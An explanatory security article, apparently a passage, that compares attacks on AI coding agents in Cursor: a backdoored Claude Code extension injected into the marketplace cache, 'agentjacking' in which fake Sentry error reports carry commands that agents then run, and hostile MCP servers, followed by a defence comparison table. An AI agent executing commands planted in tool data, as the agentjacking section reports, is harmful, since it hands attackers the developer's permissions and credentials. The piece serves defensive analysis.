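Developers can use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, inside Cursor through an extension. On 29 October 2026, Cursor's extension marketplace served altered copies of that extension for about 11 hours.

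According to Cursor, the attack began when Fireworks, which trained and ran AI models for Cursor, exposed an access key that Cursor had issued to it. The attacker used the key to copy records of users' sessions with Cursor's agent. A few of these records still contained credentials, which the attacker used to get into some of Cursor's outside services. The attacker found more data there, including credentials that users had sent to Cursor's support team.

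The attacker used another stolen credential to put the altered extension directly into the marketplace's cache, which holds the copies sent to users. The copies in Open VSX, the public registry that supplies the marketplace, remained clean. Cursor says that at most 5,000 users requested the affected versions that day. Some of them may have received a clean copy.

Hall (2026) reported in *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise* that the attacker had placed new code before the extension's genuine code, so it ran as soon as the editor loaded the file, without any action from the user. The added code put the attacker's key on the list of keys allowed to log in to the computer remotely. It also tried to open a connection through which the attacker could log in, and set itself to restart after a reboot.

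The code also sent the attacker the computer's name, the username and the public internet address. According to *An 11-hour wait would have stopped the Claude Code extension backdoor* (Heaton, 2026), the code collected the names of settings that looked like secrets but not their values.

The attacker made mistakes, though. On a Mac, the code was supposed to turn on remote login if it was off. But macOS doesn't let an ordinary user check that setting and returns an error message instead. The code was looking for the word "Off", which isn't in that message, so it skipped the step.

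Cursor's *Security notice* says the attacker could not have logged in to most machines. Hall is more cautious because the mistake did not protect anyone who had already turned on remote login, and developers are probably more likely than most people to have done so. Cursor got the attacker's server taken offline but still told affected users to replace any credentials their machines could reach. It also warned that uninstalling the extension might not be enough, since the scripts it had installed would keep running.

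Unlike Knostic, the attacker used an extension, not an MCP server, and neither Hall nor Cursor reports any change to the editor's own code or a fake login page in the built-in browser. In both attacks, an add-on's code ran with the developer's permissions as soon as Cursor started it, before any model had made a decision.

The October attacker also didn't have to persuade anyone to install the add-on, which was the hardest part of Munis's attack. Editors update extensions in the background, as Heaton points out, so a developer who had installed the genuine extension months earlier could receive the malicious version without doing anything.

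### An honest server that passes on hostile text

Tenet Security, which specialises in securing AI agents, demonstrated a different kind of attack in June 2026 and called it "agentjacking". The attack used Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software. Developers can connect Sentry to a coding agent and ask the agent to fix the reported errors.

Sentry accepts error reports sent with a public credential, so an attacker can submit a fake one without breaking into anything. Tenet's fake reports contained commands that looked just like Sentry's own advice on fixing an error, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*. When a developer asked the agent to fix the error, the agent ran the attacker's commands with the developer's permissions.

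*A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (Tenet Security, 2026) reports an 85% success rate, 2,388 exposed organisations, and more than 100 agents that acted on what Tenet had planted. The exposed organisations are those an attacker could have tried this on, whether or not it would have worked. The success rate depends on the agents and models that Tenet tested, so it may not hold for newer ones.

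Sentry's server contained no malicious code and did its job correctly, which makes this almost the reverse of Munis's attack.

### Comparing the defences

The table shows which defences would have stopped each attack. Heaton made the judgements about approved lists and pinned versions for the Claude Code extension. The rest are inferences from how the attacks worked.

| Defence | Munis's server | postmark-mcp | Claude Code extension | Agentjacking |
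|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the source code | Probably | Only if repeated for every version | No | No |
| Approved list | Yes, unless someone had approved it | Only if the list excluded the imitation | No | No |
| Pinned versions | No | Yes, if pinned before 1.0.16 | Yes, with a gap for new installations | No |
| Avoiding auto-run | No | No | No | Perhaps |
| Sandbox for MCP servers | Yes | Probably not | No | No |
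| Integrity checks | Only with protected fingerprints | No | Yes, if checked against Open VSX | No |
| Monitoring of editor files | Perhaps, before the restart | No | No | No |
| No real logins in the built-in browser | Protects passwords only | No | No | No |
| Short-lived credentials | Limits the damage | Little effect | Probably, if Cursor had used them | Limits the damage |

Munis advises developers to review the code in an add-on's GitHub repository and not use the add-on if they have doubts. Such a review would probably have exposed his own server, which contained a script for rewriting part of Cursor.

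A developer checking postmark-mcp could have reviewed the harmless code of the official library of that name on GitHub, then installed the imitation from npm. npm doesn't require a package to match the code in a repository. Even a developer who read the npm package would have had to read it again at version 1.0.16. In the October attack, checking a repository would have revealed nothing, because the attacker had changed only the copies in Cursor's cache.

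Munis also tells developers to read what the agent has written before using it in the built-in browser. That is sensible, but none of these four cases began with code the agent wrote.

Companies often let developers run only add-ons that someone has vetted and put on an approved list. Such a list would have stopped Munis's server unless the reviewer missed the script. Whether it would have stopped postmark-mcp depends largely on how exact the list was. An entry for Postmark's official library would have kept the imitation out, but an entry for the npm package, added during the two days when it was clean, would have let the malicious version in.

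Heaton normally recommends approved lists but says one would have failed in October, because the altered extension carried Anthropic's real identifier. A company also has to do its own vetting, because a listing in a public registry is little evidence that a server is safe. CYFIRMA's *Exploitation of Model Context Protocol in Agentic AI Deployments* reports that nine of eleven public MCP registries accepted a malicious test server without review.

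Pinning keeps an add-on at a chosen version until someone changes it. Anyone who had pinned an early version of postmark-mcp would have been safe, but pinning would not have helped against Munis's server, which was malicious from the start. Heaton recommends pinning for the few extensions closest to a company's most sensitive keys.

For other extensions, Heaton suggests a waiting period. Cursor lets a team's administrator block new versions until they have been public for a set number of hours, though this is off by default. Heaton calculates that a wait of more than about 12 hours would have blocked the altered extension.

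That may be too optimistic. Heaton wrote two days before Cursor explained that the attacker had changed the cache directly. Hall mentions releases with the same version number on npm and for VS Code, which suggests the attacker replaced copies of genuine versions. If Cursor counts the hours from the genuine release, an altered copy of an older version could pass immediately.

Pinning a version has a similar gap, because a new laptop would have downloaded whatever the cache held under that version number. Recording the package's fingerprint as well would close the gap.

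A one-day wait would not have helped with postmark-mcp either, since the malicious version had been out for eight days when Koi reported it. Longer waits catch more attacks but delay security fixes.

Turning off auto-run would help only against agentjacking, because the agent would have to ask before running the attacker's command. The developer would still need to recognise the command as hostile, even though it looked like Sentry's advice on an error she had just asked the agent to fix. Telling the agent to be careful is no substitute, since agents ran the code even when told to ignore it, according to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*. With postmark-mcp, a developer could presumably have approved every email and seen nothing wrong, because the server made its copy after receiving the message.

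The most direct defence against Munis's attack is to run MCP servers in a sandbox. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends that applications sandbox local servers and give them minimal privileges by default. A server that can't write to Cursor's folder can't change the built-in browser, even if the developer approved it without reading its code. If it also can't read the home folder, the developer's source code and keys are safer. Cursor's own sandbox doesn't cover these servers, so for now the developer has to set one up, for example with a container, which gives a program its own isolated set of files.

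Restricting file access would have done little to stop postmark-mcp, which needed only the emails and an internet connection. Limiting which network addresses it could contact might have blocked the copying, unless the server added its maker as another recipient. The Claude Code extension is even harder to confine, because a coding agent has to edit files and run commands to be useful. In agentjacking, the agent runs the hostile command, not Sentry's server, so a sandbox would have to contain the agent's commands.

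Integrity checks would have been most useful in October. Goldberg could replace the editor's own fingerprints, but Open VSX had a clean copy of the Claude Code extension on systems the attacker had apparently not entered. If the editor had compared each download with a fingerprint obtained directly from Open VSX, it would have detected the altered copy. Integrity checks would not have caught postmark-mcp, because its own maker published the malicious version.

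A separate program monitoring the editor's files might have warned the developer of Munis's attack before she restarted Cursor, but it would have needed to distinguish the attack's changes from those made by an ordinary update or a theme extension.

The other three attacks did not change the editor's files, so only broader monitoring of the computer could have helped. Phorion, Hall's company, sells such monitoring for Macs and found the October backdoor, which added a login key and a startup entry to the machine. Agentjacking got past the usual security tools, according to The Next Web, presumably because an agent running a command for its developer looks like normal work.

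Keeping real logins out of the built-in browser is comparatively easy. If the developer uses only test accounts there, Munis's form would collect only a test password, and the browser would hold no valuable sessions. She can sign in to real accounts in her ordinary browser, although a hostile program could attack that browser too.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them. They might have stopped the October attack before it reached any developer. The session records that the attacker copied were mostly from 2025, and some of the credentials in them evidently still worked. If those credentials had expired within a day, the attacker would probably have got no further than copying the records.

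Cursor also says it discovered the intruder before the altered extension was released. If so, at least one stolen credential still worked after Cursor had begun revoking them. Revoking credentials would help a developer less if a hostile program were still running on her computer, because the program could steal each new credential as it arrived.
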